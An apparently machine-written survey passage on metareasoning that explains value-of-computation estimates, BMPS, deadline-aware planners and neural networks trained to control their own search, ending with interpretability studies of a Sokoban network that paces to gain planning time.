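These tests account for moves and planning cycles, but not the time needed to calculate the VOC. The rule is quick, so this omission probably matters less than it did for the Othello programs, but a real drone would drift during that calculation too.

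### Why looking further ahead did worse

When Lin and colleagues extended the myopic rule's predictions over several cycles of thinking, the agent did worse, though they had expected it to do better. Each predicted fall in the bounds was based on the previous prediction, so the errors accumulated.

For example, suppose a bound has just fallen by 8. The rule predicts that the next fall will be half as large on average, which is 4, and if we extend it indefinitely, all the later falls add up to 8. If each fall is really 80% of the one before, the next will be 6.4 and the total 32. The rule's prediction is then too low by 2.4 for the next cycle and by 24 for the whole run.

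Looking further ahead helped in the sampling problem with a sure 0.7 because the program had the exact probability of every result. Lin and colleagues had only a rough guess about how their planner would progress. Looking further ahead therefore helps only to the extent that a system can predict its own computations. They report their finding about lookahead in one sentence, without figures, and it concerns one planner with one crude model of its progress, so a better model might reverse it. They suggest learning such a model from experience, but warn that a planner's behaviour depends heavily on the problem and on its starting estimates.

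### Planning against a deadline

In the wind tests, thinking too long increases the total penalty for the journey. In the problem Shperberg and colleagues study, an agent divides its time among plans that may expire, so thinking too long can make the goal impossible to reach. They conjecture that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, not just NP-hard.

A fixed schedule can be optimal if the deadlines are known, but with uncertain deadlines the agent may have to adapt as it goes. In one example, the best fixed schedule works on plan 1 and then on plan 2, and succeeds with probability 0.75. But there is a one in ten chance that plan 1 takes one unit of time instead of two. If plan 1 ends early and turns out to be useless, the agent has time for plan 3, which takes longer than plan 2 but is more likely to work. Switching to plan 3 in that case raises the overall chance of success to 0.755.

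The gain here is tiny, and the greedy rule, which works on the plan with the best rate of progress, does well without solving the whole problem. It outperformed the schedule designed for diminishing returns mainly in tests with uncertain deadlines, where it succeeded in 73% of runs on average, compared with 41% for the schedule. With known deadlines, the figures were 82% and 78%.

Even this rule was too slow for use inside a real planner. A planner's list of unfinished plans usually grows exponentially, and recalculating a rate for each plan at every step would take most of the available time. In *Beyond Cost-to-go Estimates in Situated Temporal Planning*, Coles, Shperberg and colleagues reduced the rule to a single score per plan:

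$$\hat{Q} = \frac{\max(0,\, D - e)}{e} + \frac{\alpha}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated time until the plan expires, which the planner keeps above a small minimum, and $e$ is the estimated time needed to finish it. The first term favours plans with a lot of time relative to the work left, and the second favours urgent ones. On 42 problems about robots in a factory, planners using this score solved 27 to 30 in time, depending on $\alpha$, while a standard planner solved 21. With a large negative $\alpha$, which favours the least urgent plans, planners using the score still solved 27. So most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the time left with the work left rather than from giving priority to urgent plans.

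Sometimes the agent has to act before any plan is complete. A robot making dinner may need to put water on to boil before it has worked out the rest of the recipe. In *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues added this possibility to the model. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* then accounted for the information that further search would provide before the robot commits itself. The full problem is intractable, and even the version that looks one step ahead is too slow. Its running time grows as the product of the square of the number of time steps, the fourth power of the number of plans, and the number of possible observations. With 100 time steps, ten plans and 100 observations, one decision takes on the order of ten billion operations.

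The planner in that paper therefore used rough estimates. It took an action early only if this seemed to raise the chance of success by more than a set threshold, and only after it had searched the action's consequences to some minimum extent. The second condition was necessary because the planner's estimates were too optimistic about possibilities it had hardly examined. Acting on such an estimate is riskier than using it to choose what to search, because an action may be impossible to undo, while a poor choice of what to search wastes only a little time.

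Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2025) replaced this condition with a simpler method in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*. Their planner alternates between two rankings of the same unfinished plans. The first is based on how close each plan seems to the goal. The second is based on the chance of missing the deadline if the agent had already started carrying out the plan, which directs the search towards actions the agent might soon have to take. They tested the planner on 100 factory problems at eight simulated computer speeds, making 800 attempts with each number of robots.

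| Robots | Waits for a complete plan | 2024 planner | Two rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 591 | 588 | 593 |
| 2 | 108 | 259 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 99 | 112 |

The first two planners used their best settings for each speed, while the new one used the same threshold throughout. With one robot, acting early offered little benefit. With two or three, the search was much larger, and a planner that waited for a complete plan usually ran out of time.

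The latest version, described in *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026), adds goals that are desirable but not essential, so the agent may keep searching after it has found an acceptable plan. The paper gives an example in which the agent has time to pursue only one of two options. The safe option is sure to produce a plan that costs 15. The risky option has an even chance of producing a plan that costs 5, and otherwise fails, which costs 100. The safe option is better, since the risky one costs 52.5 on average. But if the agent already has a plan that costs 20, it can use that plan if the risky option fails. The risky option then costs 12.5 on average, which makes it the better choice.

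They also describe optimal metareasoning as intractable, and adapt the greedy rule to rank unfinished plans by expected gain in value per unit of time. The resulting planner and an earlier one gave different results on six published problems, and the new planner left fewer goals unmet on five of them. On one of those five, the average number of unmet goals fell from 11.6 to zero.

All these planners have to estimate how much a delay would worsen the outcome. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, a 2026 paper on "any-start-time" planning, shows how to calculate this in advance when the agent knows how the world will change. The planner finds the best plan for every possible starting time, so an agent considering more search can quickly look up how much later it would arrive.

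## Learning the value of computation from two bounds

Planners with time limits mostly use formulas that people designed and tuned by hand. Callaway and colleagues instead had a program learn its formula from practice problems. Learning a separate value for every possible belief would take far too long, so they began by finding upper and lower bounds on the value.

Before we subtract its own cost, a computation is worth $\mathbb{E}[V^*(B')] - U(b)$ in the notation of the metalevel MDP. We already have an upper limit on this, the value of perfect information. The gain from running the computation and then stopping is a lower limit, because the system is always free to stop. Therefore

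$$\mathrm{VOI}_1(c,b) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V^*(B')] - U(b) \;\le\; \mathrm{VPI}(b)$$

The lower limit, $\mathrm{VOI}_1(c,b) = \mathbb{E}[U(B')] - U(b)$, is the myopic estimate with the cost added back.

In the tornado example with one city, the limits are 0 and 0.45. The plan of running up to two simulations shows that the first is worth at least 0.14. Some weighted average of the two limits equals the true value, but the right weights differ between beliefs, and finding them would require solving the whole problem. Callaway and colleagues' method, *Bayesian metalevel policy search* (BMPS), uses the same weights for every belief and finds by trial which work best overall.

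### The formula and its training

The upper limit can be much too high when there are many unknown quantities. With 20 cities, perfect information covers all of them, while a simulation concerns only one. BMPS therefore adds a third quantity, $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(c,b)$, the value of learning only the unknowns that are relevant to computation $c$. The designer has to specify these unknowns, such as the chance of damage to the simulated city in the tornado problem, or every reward on any path through the position that a planner inspects.

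The full estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1(c,b) + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}(b) + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(c,b) - w_4\,\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight on cost is between 1 and the largest number of computations allowed, because it may take many computations to get the benefits in the other terms. The program runs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

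$\mathrm{VPI}(b)$ is the same for every computation, so it affects when the program stops but not which computation it picks. The choice between computations depends on the myopic term, the relevant-information term and any difference in cost.

Suppose that in the one-city example the program gives a weight of 0.5 to $\mathrm{VOI}_1$, 0.5 to the value of perfect information, and 2 to the cost of 0.05. The estimate for the first simulation is 0.225 - 0.10 = 0.125, so the program runs it. If the simulation shows damage, the value of perfect information falls to 0.09, the estimate becomes -0.055, and the program stops. If it shows no damage, $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ rises to 0.33 and the value of perfect information to 0.81, so the program continues. The program avoids the myopic controller's mistake without calculating the combined value of two simulations.

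BMPS uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning settings when each trial takes a lot of time, to find good weights. It picks a set of weights, runs the resulting policy on many simulated problems, and averages the total reward. It then fits a statistical model of how reward depends on the weights, and uses the model to pick the next set. Three of the four weights must add up to 1, so it has only three numbers to find.

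### Three tests against the optimum

In Callaway and colleagues' test of when to stop computing, a program has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a stock will rise or fall. A correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Each computation gives one piece of noisy evidence, and the program can run at most 29. The problem is small enough to solve exactly by working backwards.

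A myopic controller does badly here because it stops after one observation. A second observation can at most produce a tie, which can't improve the prediction. BMPS scored 20% higher than the myopic controller on average at the costs where the optimal policy made more than one observation. It was never more than 5.2% below the optimum, and for costs above 0.0025 the difference was too small to detect.

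Callaway and colleagues also checked how well a weighted sum can match the exact value of a computation. When each computation cost 0.001, the best fit was 0.76 times the value of perfect information, plus 0.46 times the myopic value, minus 4.5 times the cost. It explained 91% of the variation between beliefs. At a cost of 0.1, the myopic estimate alone was the best fit, and it was essentially perfect. So correcting the myopic estimate matters when the cost is low, because a good policy then runs long series of computations.

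To test how a program divides its effort, they used the Bernoulli selection problem of Hay and colleagues, with two to five options and at most 24 simulations. The methods they compared with their own included a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to predict the total reward that follows each possible action.

Callaway and colleagues tested planning on a branching tree with a reward of 1 or -1 at each position. The program can inspect rewards, but each inspection incurs a penalty. When it stops, it takes the path with the highest expected total. A tree with three levels of branching has 15 positions and about 14 million possible beliefs, since each reward may be 1, -1 or uninspected. With four levels, there are about 600 trillion possible beliefs. They calculated the optimum for two and three levels, but didn't attempt it for larger trees because it would have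 taken much more than six hours.

| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning, two to six levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 0.660 | not calculated |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | not tested |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | -1.740 |

The scores are average rewards minus the cost of computing, given per step of the path for planning. In the selection problem, BMPS closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the myopic policy and the optimum. The blinkered policy did very slightly better because of its results at the lowest costs, so learning added nothing in a problem with independent options. The deep Q-network trained on more than five times as many practice problems as BMPS but did worse than the myopic policy, which suggests that the three information terms contributed a lot.

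Options aren't independent in the planning problem, because one reward can lie on many paths, so Callaway and colleagues had to adapt the blinkered policy. BMPS beat the adapted version. On the trees small enough to solve exactly, BMPS reached 98.4% of the optimum. Its lead over the myopic policy grew with the size of the tree.

For example, suppose the best path found so far is worth 2, and a separate path has three uninspected rewards. No single inspection can make the separate path the better choice. But inspecting its rewards in turn, and stopping at the first -1, has a one in eight chance of finding a path worth 3. On average, this gains 0.125 and takes 1.75 inspections, so it is worthwhile if each inspection costs less than about 0.07.

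### Counting the time spent choosing

These scores don't include the computing that BMPS itself uses. Callaway and colleagues included it in a version of the tornado problem where a manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a badly hit city costs 20. If choosing a simulation takes $t_{\mathrm{MR}}$ and running it takes $t_{\mathrm{sim}}$, the number of simulations in time $T$ is

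$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{t_{\mathrm{MR}} + t_{\mathrm{sim}}} \right\rfloor$$

Each city starts with a 10% estimated chance of serious damage. One simulation showing no damage lowers it to 5%, where staying and evacuating have the same expected loss. The first simulation of any city therefore has a myopic value of zero. A second such result lowers the chance to 3.3%, which puts the expected loss from staying a third of a unit below that of evacuating.

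BMPS took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation, but the calculation allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice. With simulations of 15 minutes each, that allowance reduces the number of simulations from 96 to 95. BMPS made better evacuation decisions than a manager who divided the simulations equally among the cities, for every simulation length tested, from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. But equal division is a weak baseline, and the test didn't include the myopic or blinkered policies.

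In further tests with unrealistically fast simulations, BMPS often still outperformed the competing method when it could run only half as many simulations. It stopped being useful when choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

The program does all its learning in advance. Callaway and colleagues trained one set of weights for 20 cities and 50 simulations, and used it for both 10 and 30 cities. But at each step, the program must recalculate the information terms from its current beliefs. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, although a program can estimate it by random sampling. The program also needs an exact model of how each computation might change its beliefs.

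*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) used this approach on a problem with no practical exact solution. It modelled people choosing between snacks, where looking at a snack gives a noisy impression of how much one would enjoy it. The approximate policy favours looking at snacks that seem good but whose value is uncertain, and with three snacks it concentrates on the best two. People's eye movements showed broadly similar patterns. This similarity supports the policy as a model of attention but can't show how close the policy is to the optimum.

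### One set of weights for every belief

When BMPS makes a choice, it estimates the gain from one more computation and adds a share of the gain from having perfect information. Training determines how large that share should be on average. BMPS doesn't examine the later computations that the next one might make useful.

This average can be wrong for a particular belief. Suppose that in two problems, one simulation is useless by itself and perfect information is worth the same. Two simulations are enough to find out what matters in one problem, but the other takes two hundred. If the penalty per simulation is also the same, the formula gives the first simulation the same score in both, though it may be worth running only in the problem that needs two. If the practice problems include both kinds, training will produce a compromise between them.

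BMPS is therefore a corrected myopic score, with a lookahead depth of one. The correction carries some information about long-run effects, because its weights were chosen by the total reward from whole series of computations. That was enough to get close to the optimum in Callaway and colleagues' tests, but the problems within each test were very similar. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* that earlier learned methods relied on features researchers designed for each domain, and they train a neural network without them.

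### Choosing a goal before a path

Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, tried to make BMPS practical for larger problems. Their planner routes an aeroplane through a network of airports. Each flight makes a profit or a loss, which the planner can find out in advance for a fee of 1. With five final destinations and 17 other airports on the way to each, there are 90 hidden values. If the planner sorts these values into four ranges, each value is either still unknown or in one of the four, so there are $5^{90}$ possible beliefs.

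The new method splits the problem into two parts and learns separate weights for each. The planner first compares destinations only by their own value, then inspects only airports on the way to the destination it has chosen. When choosing its next inspection, it compares at most about 18 airports instead of 90.

Consul and colleagues also corrected a bias in the original formula, which credits a computation with the benefit of many later ones but bases the cost term on a single computation. The program therefore inspected places where many paths meet too readily, even if their values were irrelevant. In the new formula, the cost term includes every inspection needed to obtain the information that the benefit terms assume. This also helps to distinguish a benefit that requires two inspections from one that requires two hundred.

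Finally, they found a faster way to calculate the value of perfect information. If two airports follow one another with no other connections between them, the program replaces them with a single airport whose value is the sum of their values. If two airports are alternatives between the same neighbours, it replaces them with one that has the distribution of the larger value. It repeats these steps until one airport is left. In a network of 216 airports, this reduced the time for one calculation from 328 seconds to 0.013 seconds without changing the result.

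| Method | Score, five destinations | Seconds per problem | Largest network in eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMPS, whole problem | 204.4 | 203 | 36 airports |
| BMPS, split | 206.5 | 9.3 | 180 airports |
| BMPS, split, with merging | same | 0.27 | 540 airports |
| Myopic rule, whole problem | 205.4 | 102 | 180 airports |
| Myopic rule, split | 206.6 | 14.6 | 2,520 airports |

Splitting the problem saved a great deal of time without lowering the score. The best conventional search method scored only 156.6. But the learned weights made no detectable difference, since the myopic rule did just as well and could handle the largest networks. This is probably because one inspection reveals an airport's full value, and destinations vary so much in value that a single inspection can easily change the choice, so the program rarely needs several inspections before any of them helps.

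BMPS found a strategy that inspects destinations until it finds a good one, then works backwards from there, and abandons a path as soon as it finds a large loss. It found the same kind of strategy without the split, so the strategy wasn't a product of the split. Consul and colleagues taught the strategy to people by showing them ten demonstrations. In a game with ten destinations, these people scored 204 on average, compared with 177 for people who had only practised.

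Splitting the problem lowers the score when the path matters more than the destination. It reduced the score by 10% when the value of the longest path had a standard deviation of 46 and the values of the two destinations had standard deviations of 12 and 15. In another test, every route to a destination passed through an airport with a 10% chance of a loss of 1,500. A planner that couldn't change its destination after discovering the loss scored -80 on average. With a rule for switching destinations, it scored 51, compared with 39 for BMPS on the whole problem. BMPS may have scored lower because one set of weights was too crude for all 60 airports. The switching rule isn't optimal either, because it ignores other destinations while the current one still looks better than their average.

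Later work on larger problems didn't always keep the learned weights. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) uses a myopic policy for planning problems in which the program can inspect the same location any number of times. In the sampling problems, myopic rules did worst with repeated measurements of one option, so using a myopic policy here may make planning somewhat worse.

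### Learning how a planner progresses

Budd and colleagues point out that BMPS needs an exact model, which nobody has for a practical planning algorithm, because predicting exactly how the planner will progress on a problem is at least as hard as solving the problem. They also object that the information terms take too long to calculate on complex problems. They instead run the planner on many problems and train a deep Q-network on the results.

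They tested this on two grid problems. In one, a vehicle looks for treasure on the sea floor, where deeper treasure tends to be worth more. In the other, a car has to get round a racetrack. In both, an attempt to accelerate sometimes fails. The program can plan for up to 20 rounds before it moves, and each round adds a penalty between 0 and 10, depending on the problem.

Before each round, the network receives a few measurements of the planner's progress and facts about the problem, such as the maximum speed, the chance that acceleration fails and the penalty for planning. It then either carries out the current plan or runs another round with one of four planner settings. The lowest setting eventually finds the best plan, but higher settings produce a rough plan sooner.

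The planner calculates only upper and lower bounds on the current plan's cost, so the program has no exact measure of how good the plan is. During training, Budd and colleagues repeatedly simulate the final plan after the network stops planning, and add the plan's average cost to the penalties for planning. The network gradually learns to predict this total from its observations. In effect, it learns a performance profile that depends on the problem and on the planner's progress so far.

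On 1,000 new problems of each kind, this method had significantly lower total costs than two alternatives. The first assumed the plan's cost was halfway between the bounds. Because the bounds are very loose at first, its network tended to stop too early on the treasure problems. The second measured the plan's quality after every round, which raised the cost of planning by 50 to 100%, and its network learned to stop almost at once.

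The full method also learned to plan for fewer rounds when the penalty for planning was high, and to use settings that gave rough plans quickly. Withholding the facts about the problem, including the penalty, did the most harm on the treasure problems. On the racetrack, withholding the measurements of progress made no significant difference, so the network may have relied more there on the type of problem than on how planning was going.

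Budd and colleagues didn't test the myopic rule of Lin and colleagues, because it would have stopped after one round on almost every problem. The planner usually needed several rounds to produce any plan, and after a round without improvement, the rule predicts none from the next. The trained network can continue through these rounds because its estimate for planning another round includes the results of later ones. It learned this estimate from complete training runs, so it doesn't simulate later rounds when it makes a choice. The network goes further than BMPS, which can only adjust the weights on a few quantities calculated from current beliefs. But nobody knows the optimum for these problems, so we can't tell how much improvement is still possible.

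### When the rewards are unknown too

In Budd and colleagues' tests, the planner has an accurate model of the world and only has to find a good plan. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, consider an agent that must also learn about the world by acting in it. Their agent has a fixed number of pulls on several slot machines with unknown success rates, and keeps what it wins. It therefore has two kinds of belief: what it has learned about the machines, and how much of the tree of possible future pulls it has worked through.

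If the agent hasn't worked through any of that tree, it assumes it will stay with one machine for all the remaining pulls. Each computation adds one possible pull and its results to the tree, at a fixed cost. For example, suppose machine 1 has paid out on three of five pulls, machine 2 is untried, and five pulls are left. Staying with machine 1 should pay 2.86 and staying with machine 2 should pay 2.50. After one computation, the agent sees that it could try machine 2 once and return to machine 1 if it gets nothing. This plan is worth 2.98, so the agent switches to machine 2.

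Two theorems reduce the number of cases to consider. The first is that an optimal agent needs to compute only if doing so will change its next pull. If the pull would be the same anyway, the agent can pull first and compute afterwards, when it knows the result and can ignore the possibilities that didn't happen. The agent should therefore stop computing as soon as its choice changes.

The second theorem is that in these problems computing never lowers the agent's estimate of any machine's value. The estimate therefore lies between the value of staying with one machine and the value under a perfect plan. If the estimate for the favourite is higher than every other machine's value under a perfect plan, no computation can change the choice. Suppose machine 1 has paid out on its only pull, machine 2 is untried and two pulls are left. Machine 1 is worth 1.33, while starting with machine 2 is worth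 at most 1.17, so the agent should pull machine 1 without computing further.

With two machines, Godara and Alemán could solve the full problem by brute force for only two pulls, but the theorems let them solve it for up to six. For longer tasks, they limited how many computations the agent could run before each pull. Allowing one, two or three made no difference to their results, and they conclude that a low limit is close to optimal, though they couldn't compare their solutions to these longer tasks with the true optimum.

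Their agent may run a single computation at a time, but it values that computation by working backwards through the rest of the task, including later pulls and computations, so it doesn't make the single-step assumption. Rules that planned one or two pulls ahead before every pull, and then discarded the plan, earned about as much as never computing. Planning three pulls ahead earned only slightly more, even though such rules use many more computations.

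Godara and Alemán use the method to explain human behaviour. As the penalty for computing rises, their agent explores less and repeats its choices more often, and experiments have found the same changes in people under time pressure or mental load. The method isn't a practical controller, because its stopping test uses the values under a perfect plan, which an agent could know only by first solving the slot-machine problem.

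## Neural networks trained to control their own search

Budd and colleagues' network predicts the total cost of planning for another round and compares it with the cost of stopping. A program can also learn a metalevel policy without predicting these costs or calculating a value of computation.

### How training can replace lookahead

Given a choice between a sure 0.7 and an unknown option, with 0.001 subtracted for each sample, the myopic controller never takes a sample. An untrained policy could instead flip a coin after each sample to decide whether to take another, and then pick the option that looks better. Runs that begin with a sample score about 0.009 more on average, after the subtractions, than stopping at once, because some of them continue long enough to find that the unknown option is better.

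Reinforcement learning can learn this difference. The simplest method, REINFORCE, lets the policy choose partly at random. After each run, REINFORCE makes the choices in that run more likely if the total reward was high and less likely if it was low. Over many runs, the policy becomes more likely to take the first sample. The trained policy takes that sample without considering what might follow, because sampling in that belief tended to lead to higher total reward during training.

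The method can also fail if each sample subtracts 0.01. The optimal policy still samples, but the coin-flipping policy now loses about 0.009 by starting to sample. Training may therefore teach it to stop at once, before it has learned to continue sensibly. A policy that always stops at once gets no more experience of sampling, so it can end up as short-sighted as the myopic rule.

There is also a theoretical reason why training might not lead to thinking. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) models thoughts as actions that change only the agent's internal state. If rewards count for less the later they arrive, and thinking delays them, the optimal policy never thinks. It already chooses the best action in every situation, so it gains nothing by thinking. Training can therefore favour thinking only while the agent's immediate responses are still imperfect.

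### Learning to search in Hex

In 2016, Hay trained a metalevel policy for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The state of the metalevel problem consists of the search tree and a pointer to the position the program is working on. *Metalevel RL for MCTS*, Langlois's slides on Hay's thesis, describes an agent that can either compute further, up to a maximum number of simulated moves, or play. Its network's inputs include the number of visits to each part of the tree, the average result there and the depth of the current position.

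Hay's class of policies includes UCT as a special case, so training could start from UCT instead of from random choices. That avoids much of the danger in the coin-flipping example, because the policy already searches reasonably well when training begins. Starting from UCT, reinforcement learning found policies that beat it when the number of computations was smaller.

A game of Hex produces only one result, after a great many computations. Hay therefore also proposed a way to provide *shaping rewards*, extra rewards during the search that let a program learn sooner which steps helped. In the standard form, each step earns the change in some running score. If the score goes from 0.50 to 0.48 and then to 0.60, the two steps earn -0.02 and 0.12. These rewards add up to the overall change of 0.10, so a program can't earn more by repeatedly raising and lowering the score.

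Two things probably explain why the gain appeared at small budgets. A longer search contains more choices, so each one affects the result of the game less, and its effect is harder to detect in training. With enough simulations, UCT also finds the best move despite wasting some of them, so a better rule for choosing simulations improves it less.

### Learning which branch to simulate

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, worked directly on the problem of crediting individual choices. Their program keeps the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaces its formulas with neural networks. Each position in the tree stores a list of 128 numbers instead of an average result. One network updates these lists after each simulation, another picks the branches to follow, and a third uses the list at the root to choose a move. The program controls where it searches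 but not when it stops, and in the main tests it ran 25 simulations before every move.

The test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues trained the program to predict the moves of a much larger search, an ordinary tree search that played 250,000 levels with about 2,000 simulations per move. Playing those levels took roughly 30 billion simulations, so the program's 25 simulations per move rely on a very large amount of earlier computation.

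The choice of branches earns a reward based on how much probability the program ends up giving to the correct move. The reward for each simulation is the change in the logarithm of that probability. Suppose one simulation lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, and the next, which builds on it, raises it to 0.8. The simulations earn -0.69 and 2.08. The training method credits the choices in the first simulation with

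$$-0.69 + \gamma \times 2.08$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the credit is 1.39, and training encourages the first simulation. With $\gamma = 0$ the credit is -0.69, and training discourages it. Guez and colleagues link this second setting to the single-step assumption of Russell and Wefald. A myopic reward in training therefore produces the same kind of mistake as a myopic estimate at run time.

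Yet $\gamma = 1$, which matches the true objective, didn't work best. Lower values, which give less weight to long-run effects, did better at various stages of training and kept a smaller advantage near the end. A search of 25 simulations can involve up to 300 choices of branch, and the effect of an early choice on the final answer is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. The network can learn these long-run effects only if they are detectable during training.

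| Method | Simulations per move | Levels solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search with a learned evaluation | 25 | about 30% |
| Tree search with a learned evaluation and learned move preferences | 25 | about 65% |
| MCTSnet | 25 | 84% |

The first method needed about 20 times as many simulations to match the MCTSnet. But much of the MCTSnet's lead comes from the richer information it stores rather than from better choices of branch, since a version that picked branches at random already did reasonably well. The learned choices beat both random ones and a version that chose branches only by move preferences learned in advance, although that version also did well.

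An MCTSnet can in principle run any number of simulations. When Guez and colleagues compared search sizes, they tested each network with the same number of simulations it was trained on. Larger searches generally did better, but the comparison doesn't show whether a network trained on 25 simulations could make good use of 100.

### Learning when to stop imagining

A year earlier, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues had trained a controller that could stop its own search (*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, 2017). In their task, a spaceship must reach its mothership in exactly 11 time steps. It can fire its thrusters only once, at the start, and the gravity of up to five planets bends its path.

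One network proposes a thrust. A second, called the manager, either carries out the proposal or sends it to an "expert", a model that predicts where the ship would go. The first network then uses the prediction to propose a new thrust, and the manager chooses again. If there are several experts, the manager also picks which one to consult. Its training minimises the total loss

$$L_T = L_P + \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \tau_{k_n}$$

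where $L_P$ measures how far the ship ends up from its target, $N-1$ is the number of consultations, and $\tau_{k_n}$ is the price of the expert consulted at step $n$. This is a metalevel MDP with the sign reversed, and Hamrick and colleagues trained the manager on it with REINFORCE.

With five planets, an agent that fired immediately had an average loss of 0.583. An agent that always consulted an exact simulator a fixed number of times reduced this to 0.068 at best, not counting the penalty for each consultation. The manager learned to consult less when the penalty was higher. At a given penalty, it consulted more on the scenes where the agent that fired immediately did badly.

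The baseline was the best fixed number of consultations for each penalty per consultation. The manager's total loss was typically 15% lower than the baseline's with the exact simulator and 11% lower with a learned one. Since no other fixed number would have beaten the baseline, the manager's advantage must come from adapting to individual scenes.

The manager was less successful at choosing between two experts. It mostly used the more reliable one, but only 9% of the trained versions beat the best fixed number of consultations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this partly to a term they had added to the reward to keep the manager's choices random. Without it, the manager would learn to act immediately, because early in training the proposed thrusts are poor however long the system deliberates. This is the same problem as in the coin-flipping example. But the added randomness also made the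 manager consult experts when the penalty for doing so was so high that it should have acted immediately.

The experiment limited the system to ten consultations and didn't test longer runs. It therefore shows that a network can learn when to stop within a familiar range, but not that the network would stop sensibly outside that range.

### A Sokoban network that paces

The manager has a separate choice for "think again", and its training penalizes thinking. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a Sokoban network with no such choice, no simulator and no search procedure. It takes the board as input and outputs a move, but it keeps an internal memory between moves. Three layers of the network run three times before each move, so each move adds nine layers of computation to what is already in memory. The network solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to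 compute before its first move, while the board stayed the same.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy of the network and found that it sometimes gains this extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box before continuing with the puzzle. It can't wait in place because its only actions are moving up, down, left or right. Each step has a reward of -0.1, so a six-step circle reduces the total reward by 0.6. Placing a box on a target earns 1, and finishing the level earns 10.

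The pacing might serve no purpose, so Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that it helps the network plan. They used probes, simple formulas that read the network's intended box movements from its internal activity. They measured the accuracy of these intended movements with a score that penalises both missed and false predictions. On hard levels, accuracy was 51% when the network began pacing in a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other runs. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 points otherwise. So the network tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

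They also intervened directly:

- When they held the board still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps on a still board, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new networks that could also do nothing, at a smaller penalty than for moving, the networks replaced many of their pacing steps with waiting. The total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

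Together, these tests are good evidence that most of the pacing serves to gain time, though Taufeeque and colleagues think a small fraction is accidental. This network also supports the argument about training better than the two earlier systems do. Training made the pacing common even though nobody rewarded the network for thinking and every circle immediately lowers its reward. The benefit comes later, when the network avoids a push that would have made the level unsolvable.

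Giving the network six extra steps while the board stayed still raised its success rate by 4.7%, but beyond 16 steps the rate fell slightly. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra time, it placed its first box about four steps too early without that time.

The network trained only on boards of ten by ten squares, including the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so that it could play on larger boards. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size. They also built simple levels with one long zigzag path. The network solved these up to a size of 15 by 15 squares but failed on all larger ones, however much time it had to compute.

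### What happens during the extra time

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network of the same design and found that it builds many paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and abandons those that turn out to be blocked. When they changed the plan inside the network, its moves changed to match. The network began to form plans at the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra time.

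It was less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares complete plans by their value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. The time the network needed for a level also didn't correlate with the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. Particular parts of the network's memory act as maps of the board. A high value at a square on one map means that a box there will go right, on another map it means that the box will go down, and so on. The network's connections extend these paths by a few squares each time the layers run. An obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases it. If two paths lead away from the same box, the stronger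 one suppresses the other.

This explains why more time helps, since a long path needs many rounds to get from a box to a target. More time alone wasn't enough on the large zigzags, where the limit may have been the network's ability to hold a long plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, longer paths became stable and the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares.

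The mechanism also suggests a simple way the network could control its thinking time. It might push a box only when one path from that box is strong enough, and pace until then. It would not need to estimate how much another round of thinking would help. This is only a guess, but it fits the finding that the network starts pacing in circles when its plan is poor.

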